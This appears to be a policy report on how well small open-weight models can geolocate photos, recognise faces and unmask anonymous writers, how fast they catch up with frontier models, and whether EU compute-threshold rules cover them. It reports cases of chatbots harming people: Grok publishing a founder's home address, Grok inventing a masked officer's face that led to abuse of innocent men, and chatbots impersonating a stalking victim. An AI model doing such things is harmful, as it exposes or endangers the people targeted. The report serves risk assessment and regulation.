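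A photo's caption can matter more than which model an attacker uses. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested ten models on 1,080 Korean street scenes, first with the image alone and then with a caption added. From the image alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km for 15.9% of scenes and GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker model, for 3.1%. When the caption resembled a check-in that revealed the place or somewhere near it, Gemini's figure rose to 56.5% and GPT-4.1 nano's to 21.9%, which is higher than Gemini's from the image alone.

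Vaguer captions about everyday activities had no consistent effect. Models still performed differently when given revealing captions, and Qwen2-72B came within 1 km for only 1.6% of scenes. Qwen2-72B was the smallest open-weight model tested, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about models that fit on one graphics card.

In the Korean test, residential areas and natural settings were the hardest places to pinpoint, because streets of similar housing have few distinctive features. This is somewhat reassuring for photos taken outside a home, but a stalker who can work out the location of someone's gym, their child's school or their local café from posted photos can find them without identifying their home.

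### Small models in 2026

Several teams have since trained newer or smaller open models for geolocation. Most report results on Im2GPS3k, so their scores can be roughly compared. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model. *REVERSE* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model with zoom, image search and text search. The scores for the untuned model come from *SpotAgent* (2026), which took them from earlier work.

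| Model | Parameters | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 7 billion | 8.6% | 32.5% |
| Geo-ADAPT-8B (Yu and colleagues) | 8 billion | 17.9% | 45.3% |
| REVERSE, without tools | 4 billion | 8.5% | 32.3% |
| REVERSE, with tools | 4 billion | 22.5% | 48.3% |

With tools, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly above the 19.1% that Grainge and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 without tools. The comparison is loose because prompt wording can change scores considerably. The untuned Qwen model in the first row scored only 4.3% when Grainge and colleagues tested it. Even so, a model small enough for a laptop now performs about as well on these photos as a leading closed model did in early 2025.

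Image search appears to account for most of REVERSE's gain at 1 km. Some of that gain may not carry over to real attacks. The test photos come from Flickr, so a search engine might find the same picture or another from the same visit, which it couldn't do for a photo posted an hour ago.

Adding parameters to small models improved their accuracy only slightly. REVERSE trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on up to 4 million images, and the larger model's accuracy within 25 km was less than one percentage point higher. *GeoContext* (2026) found a similar pattern among untuned models that received a hint about the location. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL placed 30.6% of photos within 1 km of the correct location and the 235-billion-parameter version placed 32.6%, compared with 52.6% for Claude Opus 5.

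However, the smaller Qwen model repeated the hint in 42% of cases, compared with 12% and 19% for the two most accurate models. Some hints were close enough to the true location that repeating them counted as correct. An attacker who already suspects a neighbourhood could easily mistake a repeated hint for confirmation, which would put whoever lives at the wrong address at risk.

Using tools over several steps also gives a model more ways to fail. When the GeoVista team first tried reinforcement learning without the worked examples, the small model gave very short answers and tended not to use its tools. Qian and colleagues describe a failure by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which identified the key clues and drew reasonable conclusions from them but stopped searching too early to find the exact location.

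Yu and colleagues found that, on their own test set, Geo-ADAPT-8B named the right city for 55.8% of photos, compared with 54.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They collected most of the images from X and divided them into training and test sets. If one person's posts ended up in both, Geo-ADAPT-8B could have done well partly by recognising that person's photos.

### Recognising the photographer

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a problem with photos by the same person affects much of the field. These photos tend to share a camera, a style and a region, so a method that has already seen some of them can match a new photo to those and copy their location without recognising the place.

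The team checked five benchmarks for test images by photographers whose work also appeared in the usual training or search data. These made up 98% of the test images in OpenStreetView-5M, a large set of street views, and 75% in YFCC4k, a set of Flickr photos. Two other benchmarks had 70% and 56%, and Im2GPS3k had none.

To measure the effect, the researchers rebuilt the training data for OpenStreetView-5M so that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. They also made a control set of the same size by removing images at random. PLONK, a specialised method that had previously been the most accurate, identified the right country for 73.2% of images after training on the control set and 46.6% after training on the separated set. Two other methods lost 27 and 39 percentage points. Training on the control set instead of the full data changed accuracy by at most 1.24 points,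 so the smaller amount of data did not cause these drops.

This changed the rankings. General-purpose models that use no such reference data kept their scores, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rose to first and second on both rebuilt benchmarks. Earlier rankings had therefore overstated the danger of specialised tools relative to general-purpose models, at least for photos by people whose other pictures the tool has never seen.

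Small general-purpose models also kept their scores, but those scores were low. On YFCC4k, the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B located 1.7% of photos to within 1 km, compared with 24.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4.3% for GLOBE, an open model fine-tuned for geolocation. Qwen reached 4.4% on the street views, but about 5% of those images had their coordinates printed in the picture, so it may often have just read them.

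Jiang and colleagues did not test GeoVista, so the effect of leakage on its results is unknown. Its training and test panoramas both came from Mapillary, a site where volunteers share street-level photos, and the GeoVista paper describes no step to keep the same photographer's images out of both sets. Fine-tuning raised city accuracy by 55 percentage points on panoramas and by 28 on ordinary photos. Leakage would produce a larger gain on panoramas, but so would a base model that had rarely seen them. GeoVista's main training stage also used only 12,000 images, compared with millions for PLONK, which leaves less room for photographers to appear in both sets. The gain on ordinary photos is the safer guide to what an attacker could do, though the paper does not describe separating photographers there either.

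This criticism does not apply to the Im2GPS3k results in the table above when a model's training photos come from the standard Flickr training set, which excludes the test photographers. But only 198 people took the 2,997 test photos, and ten of them took a third of the photos, so a difference of a few points between two small models could depend on where a few people took their pictures.

A better test would use new photos from many people, none of whom appear in any training data, and would include photos without obvious clues as well as photos with them. It would report the share of guesses that fall within 100 m of the true location as well as the share within 1 km. Until someone runs such a test on small models, the evidence supports a fairly strong claim that they can identify the city where a photo was taken, but a much weaker claim that they can identify the street.

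### Face recognition

A face can identify someone more directly than a place can, and small networks could match faces long before language models could read street signs. Google's FaceNet, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin described in 2015, turns a picture of a face into a list of 128 numbers. Training uses sets of three photos, two of one person and one of someone else, and adjusts the network until the first two lists are closer to each other than to the third by at least a set margin. The trained network also works on people who weren't in its training photos, because it has learned to compare faces in general.

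To identify a face, the system compares the face's list of numbers with those in a gallery of named faces. It reports the closest match if the distance between the two lists is below a cut-off. Lermen and colleagues used the same kind of search to match written profiles, and it needs very little computing power. FaceNet can store each face in 128 bytes, so a gallery of 10 million people needs about 1.3 gigabytes.

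*MobileFaceNets* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a face-recognition network that has about a million parameters, takes up 4 megabytes and runs on a phone. GeoVista has about 7,000 times as many parameters. The smaller network was 99.55% accurate on a widely used test of judging whether two photos show the same person.

Finding one person among millions is harder than comparing two photos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this with algorithms that companies submit. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reported for NIST in 2018 that, with good portraits, the best algorithms failed to find the right person in a gallery of 12 million less than 0.2% of the time. For at least 10% of images, ageing or poor quality made the scores too weak to separate true matches from false ones without a human check. NIST has continued the tests, and newer algorithms make fewer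 errors. However, the algorithms are mostly commercial products, and a blurred face in the background of a party photo is much harder to identify than a portrait.

False matches also become more likely as the gallery grows. If the chance of wrongly matching any one stranger is f, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N strangers is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the chance of a false match in each comparison, f, is one in a million, about 0.1% of searches of a 1,000-person gallery give a false match, compared with about 63% of searches of a million-person gallery. A system for searching a whole country therefore needs a much stricter cut-off than one for searching a single school. As with anonymous text, an attacker can identify someone more easily from a short list of suspects.

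Anyone can download a good face-recognition network, but it can't name a stranger without a labelled photo of that person to compare. Collections of labelled photos, called galleries, are scarcer than the networks. Governments have them from passports and driving licences, social networks have them from their users, and Clearview AI built one by scraping the web. A stalker is unlikely to have a gallery that large, but can assemble a small one from a company's staff page or a school yearbook.

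Controlling who may hold a gallery of named faces can limit face recognition even when the software is free. A similar rule for geolocation would have to restrict ordinary maps, because the reference material is streets and shop signs, and much of it is already online in maps, street-level imagery and search engines.

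## Estimating how soon small models gain a capability and what harm that adds

A legislature may take two years to write a rule and bring it into force, and by then people will be running different models at home. Besides test results for today's small models, a drafter therefore needs an estimate of the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight or small model reaching it. If the lag is under a year, today's best closed models roughly show what models on a home graphics card will be able to do when the rule takes effect.

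A short lag between large and small models doesn't by itself justify a rule. A small model could match last year's best chatbot and still add little harm, because a stalker could already have used the chatbot, a search engine or a private investigator.

### How a capability reaches a small model

Better training is the most general way small models gain capabilities. Developers clean their data, improve the design of the network and train small models on far more text than before. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) measured the combined effect using scores for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Puri averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and instruction-following, and found that the model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

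That finding is older than its publication date suggests, since the leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. It also concerns modest ability, because the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. A tenfold fall in size need not mean a tenfold fall in training compute. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with a tenth of the parameters uses the same training compute if it is trained on ten times as much text.

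Distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's outputs, can make the small model more capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 32B, a small model from Alibaba, on the outputs of its own large reasoning model, R1. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled version answered 62% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own chat version.

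Fine-tuning can give a much smaller model the same capability on a single task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested relation extraction, which means finding the people and things mentioned in a text and working out how they are connected. This is close to the extract stage of re-identification. Small models fine-tuned for the task rivalled frontier models that had not been. One of the small models has 360 million parameters, takes up less than 0.3 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and needs about 18 milliseconds per extraction on a consumer graphics card, or about 200,000 extractions an hour. The comparison favours the small models because only they were fine-tuned, but an attacker could fine-tune a small model too.

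Small models also have a limited store of facts, and tools help by letting them look facts up. GeoVista, for example, searched the web to help locate photos.

Quantisation and better hardware raise the size of model that a private person can run. Epoch AI estimates the memory needed as follows:

memory = (parameters × 0.54 bytes) + cache + overhead

The 0.54 bytes per parameter is typical of four-bit quantisation. The cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already read or written, takes about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, and overhead takes another 2 gigabytes. By this estimate, the largest model that fits on Nvidia's top gaming card grew from about 28 billion parameters to about 40 billion when the company increased the card's memory from 24 to 32 gigabytes.

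Longer texts leave less memory for the model. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens would need a cache of about 16 gigabytes, which reduces the limit on the newer card to roughly 25 billion parameters, although some techniques shrink the cache. Someone profiling a prolific writer can work around this limit by processing ten years of posts in batches and merging the results, but the model may then miss a connection between remarks made years apart.

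People can also run models at home that are too large for one graphics card, because some laptops share their main memory with the graphics processor. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best model that would run on a MacBook Pro, and its score on a public index rose from 10 to 47 in the two years to May 2026. A score of 40 on that index doesn't stand for twice as much ability as 20, so Hugging Face's description of the rise as a doubling every 10.7 months means little. The model that scored 47 was DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the open-weight models that Wen and Li used to identify people from interviews.

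### The measured lags

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics card lag the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It fitted a trend line to each group and measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, a little over 7 on each of two sets of exam-style questions, and 12.4 on a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

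Epoch AI has published no newer estimate for models that run on one graphics card, but later results allow a rough update. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 on the company's index of general ability. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier. However, the comparison was with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, not at its best.

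The gap then seems to have narrowed. In August 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this newer small model was one point behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, in March. Together, these results suggest that a model that runs on one graphics card was five or six months behind in August 2026, at least on this index.

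That figure depends on the version of the index, which Artificial Analysis revises as models improve. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the same model a score of 20 instead of 52 because the newer version uses harder tests. A regulator who compared a score from August with one from December would therefore measure the change in the tests. The small model is also slow, taking an average of 28.8 minutes per task, compared with a median of 15.6 for similar models.

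Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Under a stricter definition, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months.

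Government testers have concentrated on cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model on 70 short hacking exercises and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag behind frontier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

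| Measured by | What was compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, models for one consumer card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, open-weight models of any size | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, open-weight models of any size | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, open-weight models | September 2026 | about 7 months |
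| Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills, open-weight models of any size | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

None of these tests measures re-identification, geolocation or profiling. The furniture test at least requires a model to reason about photos, but it uses only 60. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

All the figures also compare today's open-weight models with past closed ones, so they don't show when an open-weight model will match a closed model released this week. AISI makes this point about two closed models from April 2026, whose cyber abilities had jumped sharply. Its estimate of four to seven months doesn't guarantee that open-weight models would repeat the jump on the same schedule.

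### Models tuned to public tests

The main objection to estimates of a short delay is that developers tune open-weight models to public benchmarks. A developer may train on the questions by accident, because copies are all over the web, or may keep adjusting a model until its scores improve. Either way, the scores rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure.

A 2026 analysis found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. It used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each of a series of scores and an open-weight model doing the same. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

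This is good evidence that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, though the true difference may be smaller. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups sometimes make a model perform slightly worse. The public and private benchmarks also differ in subject, and all three that test abstract reasoning are private.

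Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for models that fit on one card. The midpoint of the range from private tests is about 1.8 times that from public tests. If public tests understate the one-card lag by the same proportion, 6 to 12 months becomes roughly 11 to 22. The upper figure is probably too high, because the 12 months came from users' votes rather than a fixed set of questions. Someone drafting a rule in December 2026 should still expect small models to take about one to two years to reach the general ability of today's frontier models.

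### Why a narrow task can have a different lag

General indexes average many abilities, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a single ability score and checked how well it predicted their results on 38 benchmarks. It usually predicted them well. A geolocation benchmark was one of the exceptions, with Google's Gemini models doing better than their general ability implied and several of Anthropic's Claude models doing worse. (The benchmark is called GeoBench, but it is not the test of the same name used for GeoVista.)

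A single model's lag behind closed models can differ between capabilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months. It also found that GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months.

Fine-tuning is the main reason to expect a shorter lag for geolocation and profiling. Someone building a tool to locate photos can work on that task alone, while the developer of a general model has to improve it at everything. GeoVista started from a small model that was far behind GPT-5, but it named the right city more often than GPT-5 in the year GPT-5 came out.

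Small models will probably take longer to catch up on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, GPT-5 scored −10 at its medium setting. Qwen3.5 27B, which had matched it on the general index, scored −42, and a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family scored −30. More reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never stored, so a small model without web access should remain poor at recognising an obscure writer's style or the only bakery in a particular village.

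The lag behind closed models also depends on the length of the task. AISI found GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four months earlier on short hacking exercises, but with one released nearly seven months earlier on the long simulated attacks. AISI treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests. If the pattern holds for privacy, small models should learn to summarise a person's posts much sooner than they learn to search the web for that person over dozens of steps.

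Small models can also close the gap because scores on these tasks have an upper limit. No model can name the right city for more than 100% of photos. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses a model of AI progress in which one developer spends ever more on training while another spends a constant amount, and both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On measures with an upper limit, the developer with constant spending eventually catches up, because the leader has almost no room left to improve. Suppose a frontier model goes from 95% to 98% on some profiling task while a small one goes from 75% to 90%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 8.

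A small model may be useful to an attacker even if it never catches up with frontier models. Identifying which of a hundred nurses wrote a complaint takes only a certain level of accuracy, and once small models reach it, an attacker can use one to find the nurse even if frontier models are still better. The useful measurement for this kind of harm is the date when a small model first becomes accurate enough for the task, regardless of what the best model can do by then.

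### A calculation from training compute

A different approach estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given ability is falling. Ho and colleagues relate a model's ability A to its training compute F:

A = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. If better methods raise b by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, which gives a yearly reduction by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

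If a model first reaches a capability with 10²⁵ FLOP and the compute needed falls sixfold each year, reaching that capability t years later takes 10²⁵ / 6ᵗ FLOP. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three families of Meta's Llama models. The table therefore also includes the rates implied by Llama 2 alone (fourfold) and Llama 3.1 alone (twentyfold).

| Years later | Fourfold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
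|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

At the sixfold rate, the requirement takes about seven months to fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the training compute of the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Ho and colleagues give a full range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year. At the fiftyfold rate the wait would be about three months, and with no fall a model of that size and training compute would never gain the capability.

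The calculation assumes that past progress continues, and at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test the second assumption, which matters for small models. The calculation also treats the capability as part of general ability, although the geolocation results show that it may not be. It doesn't show whether the resulting model would fit on a graphics card, because a developer could use 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 2.3 billion parameters or one with 200 billion, depending on how much text the model is trained on.

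Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from larger ones, so small models trained this way could advance faster than the formula implies. A rough check suggests that they do. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a 31-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would take about 19 months to fall that far. Google's Gemma 4 31B took eight months to match GPT-5 at its low setting on Artificial Analysis's index.

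Some of the difference may come from tuning to public tests, and GPT-5 at low effort is easier to match than GPT-5 at its best. But the sixfold figure describes how quickly a developer could reach a capability from scratch, which most developers of small models don't do, so anyone who plans around it will probably expect small models to gain capabilities later than they do.

### What small models add to existing tools

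Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that studies of misuse often show that an open-weight model can do something harmful but don't compare this with what people could already do without it. Their framework for assessing marginal risk has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, describes existing defences, gives evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

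The threat is that someone unmasks an account, locates a person from a photo or infers something private about them, and then uses what they learned. This risk is already substantial. In 2019 Japanese police arrested a man accused of attacking a pop singer outside her home. The BBC reported that he had found the area by enlarging a selfie until he could see a railway station reflected in her eyes, then matching the station to images on Google Street View. He did this with patience and a free website, so a small model would have added little.

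That is probably usual when a determined attacker has one target. Someone who spends weeks investigating a person they know can notice clues that a small model misses. But suppose an attacker has many targets and 100 hours. Working by hand, they spend four hours on each account and succeed with 60%, so they try 25 accounts and unmask 15 people. With a small model that reads the posts and suggests a name, they spend ten minutes checking each result and succeed with only 20%, but they try 600 accounts and unmask 120 people. These rates are invented, but they show how a tool that succeeds less often than a human investigator could still do more harm.

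A language model lets a user do more than a search engine does. A search engine finds pages that match a query, so the user must already know what to look for. A language model can infer from a decade of comments that the writer is a nurse in Leeds with two children. Lermen and colleagues measured a large improvement over older automated methods, but they used closed models, so the improvement from a small model is likely to be smaller.

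Small models add almost nothing to the harm from facial recognition, because anyone can already pay to use PimEyes, a website that searches a large collection of faces from the web.

The comparison with closed chatbots weakens the case for regulating small models the most, because the chatbots are better at nearly all the relevant tasks and are also cheap. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent, which cost $1 to $4 per person, would cost 10 to 80 cents per person a year later, so running a small model at home saves very little money.

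Running a model at home frees the user from a company that can refuse requests or give the police a record of them. How much this adds to the risk depends on how well the company's safeguards work. For text, they may not work well, because each step of unmasking an account can look harmless, as Lermen and colleagues point out. If a closed model would have complied anyway, an open-weight model's compliance adds little risk, but the lack of a record still matters. For photos, the safeguards seem stronger. OpenAI's o4-mini often refused to give coordinates, whereas an open-weight model with its refusals removed would have produced a guess.

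Part of this risk comes from open-weight models of any size. An attacker can rent a large one from a hosting company that may monitor its customers less closely than OpenAI does. Artificial Analysis lists ten companies that host even Qwen3.8 27B, which suggests that many people who could run it themselves would rather not. Small models add to the risk because an attacker can use them without involving an outside company. This helps the attacker most with profiling and with matching accounts against a saved list. It helps less when the attacker needs a web search, because the search company receives the queries.

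This added risk is harder to defend against than misuse of a chatbot because, as AISI notes, developers cannot ban users or withdraw a model once its weights are public. People can delete old posts or stop sharing photos, but this does not remove copies that others have already made, and it leaves potential victims to protect themselves.

Small models seem to add little risk for face recognition or when a patient attacker has one target. They seem to add more when an attacker wants to profile or unmask many people at once, or to locate photos that a closed chatbot would refuse to locate. These judgements rest on capability tests and on reasoning about attackers' incentives. Nobody has tested them by giving some volunteers a small model and others only a search engine, then comparing how well each group identifies consenting targets in a fixed amount of time.

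### Documented cases

Records of actual misuse could settle some of this, but there are few of them, and AI played a different part in each.

In 2016, users of the Russian message board Dvach used the face-search service FindFace to identify women who had appeared in pornography or advertised sex work. FindFace compared photos with profiles on the social network VKontakte. Global Voices reported that the users then contacted the women's relatives and friends. This AI-aided unmasking took place years before capable language models existed.

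A Massachusetts man agreed in 2025 to plead guilty to cyberstalking a university professor. The Guardian reported that he had entered the professor's address and other personal details into chatbots on CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, which then impersonated her and invited strangers to her home. The AI made the stalking worse, but it did not infer her personal details, which he already had.

Also in 2025, OpenAI reported closing accounts whose users were apparently in China and had asked ChatGPT to help debug a surveillance tool. The tool collected social-media posts about protests and other political subjects. It seemed to run on a version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight family that includes models small enough to fit on one graphics card. OpenAI found out about the tool only because its developers used ChatGPT to debug it.

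Late that year, Futurism reported that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had published the home address of the founder of the media company Barstool Sports. He had posted a photo taken outside his house, and another user had asked Grok where it was.

The most recent case involves a false identification. After an immigration officer shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis in January 2026, users of X asked Grok to show the officer without his mask, and Grok invented a face. NPR reported that people online attached a name to the officer, and that two uninvolved men with that name became targets of abuse.

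Demonstrations are weaker evidence, because nobody was harmed. In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's smart glasses to a language model, a people-search website and the face-search engine PimEyes, and showed they could learn a stranger's name and address within a couple of minutes. They did not release the software.

No small open-weight model is known to have unmasked or located the victim in any of the five cases of misuse. The surveillance tool comes closest, because an open-weight model probably analysed the posts, but OpenAI described a system for monitoring opinion, not for unmasking a particular account. Closed services identified the victims in the FindFace and Barstool cases. The five cases come from press reports and a company's own disclosures, not a systematic survey, so they are weak evidence of how often such misuse happens.

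It is also biased towards closed services. OpenAI can report misuse of ChatGPT because it can see what its users type, and Grok's answers appeared in public, but no company sees what someone types into a model on a home computer. Puri observes that reports of AI-aided crime rarely identify the model used, and the exceptions tend to be products that investigators or journalists can examine. For example, DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude images of women, used a small image model that ran on ordinary hardware. Journalists could find this out because the makers distributed the app, but they would have no product to examine if a stalker pasted someone's posts into a downloaded model.

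The absence of known cases may therefore mean that misuse of small models is rare, because closed chatbots are easier to use and most stalkers already know their victims. It may also mean that misuse is fairly common but nobody looks for whatever traces it leaves. Police could begin to find out which is true if, when they search a suspect's computer in a stalking or harassment case, they recorded whether it contains a language model and what the suspect asked it to do.

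## Checking whether compute-threshold laws cover these models and harms

A compute-threshold law covers the use of a model to unmask an account or locate a photo only if both the model and the harm are in scope. Whether the model is in scope depends on how much compute its training used and sometimes on how much its developer earns. The harm may be out of scope because many of the duties in these laws concern only certain dangers. If a law covers small models but requires their developers to guard only against biological weapons, it does not help a woman whose stalker used one to find her through a photo. A law that protects privacy but applies only to models a hundred times larger than the one he used would not help her either.

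### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers, and the lower one covers most language models, including small ones. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. By the formula C = 6ND, a model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

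The figure is only a guide, so a model above it may be too specialised to count, and a versatile one below it may still count. Some useful tools probably fall outside even this tier. For example, the fact-extraction model with 360 million parameters would need about 46 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²³ FLOP.

The upper tier is for models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, meaning the company or person that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

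Some small models may soon enter the upper tier. A model with 40 billion parameters, about the largest that fits on one consumer graphics card, crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if its developer trains it on 42 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. Developers of such small models would, however, have a good chance of rebutting the presumption.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Designation is the most plausible way for the upper tier to reach a small model, but the argument for including GeoVista would rest on a single task, naming cities, at which it rivalled the leading models. The Act's criteria for designation mostly concern general strength and reach, such as benchmark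 results and the number of registered users. That number would leave out people who download a model to a home computer, because they don't register with anyone. Designation would also put the duties on a developer who can no longer recall the copies.

Providers of open-weight models in the lower tier are exempt from some duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. They need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. Providers lose the exemption if they make money from access to the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that this includes collecting personal data from people who want the model, unless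 the provider needs the data only for security.

Exempt providers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but neither duty covers what the model can infer about a stranger.

### Privacy as a systemic risk

Harm to privacy could count as a systemic risk, because the European Commission includes risks to fundamental rights in that category and EU law treats privacy and the protection of personal data as fundamental rights. A model that let its users identify anonymous people across a whole platform might therefore pose such a risk.

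However, the Act limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A danger that hundreds of downloadable models share is not specific to the most advanced ones, even if it affects many people. This definition and the compute threshold are therefore both obstacles to bringing re-identification by small models into the upper tier.

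The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, requires signatories to assess four risks for every model in the upper tier: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so OpenAI or Google could decide to test for large-scale unmasking. Such tests might protect people from attackers who use the leading chatbots. The developer of a small model has no duty to assess these risks unless the model enters the upper tier.

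### The rule for people who modify a model

Most people who build a specialised tool from an open-weight model are modifying a model that someone else trained. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, they may become the provider of a new model if they significantly change the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that this test applies only to modifications by someone other than the original developer. If the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result is still legally the same model.

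A fine-tuner who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model without systemic risk. A fine-tuner who exceeds the applicable threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that businesses could adapt models without much paperwork. Some evidence suggests that light fine-tuning changes a model's general ability little. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original training compute improves a language model's performance by only about 2%. They recommended that the United States start counting fine-tuning towards its threshold at 15% of the original training compute. They also noted that the effect can be much larger on narrow tasks, and locating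 photos is a narrow task.

### GeoVista worked through

GeoVista's base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went through two main rounds of training. Alibaba first trained a language model with 7.6 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. It then added a component for processing images, which brought the total to about 8.3 billion parameters, and trained on roughly 4.1 trillion more tokens of text and images. This gives:

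first round = 6 × (7.6 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP

second round = 6 × (8.3 × 10⁹) × (4.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a slight overestimate, because Alibaba trained only the image component during part of the second round.

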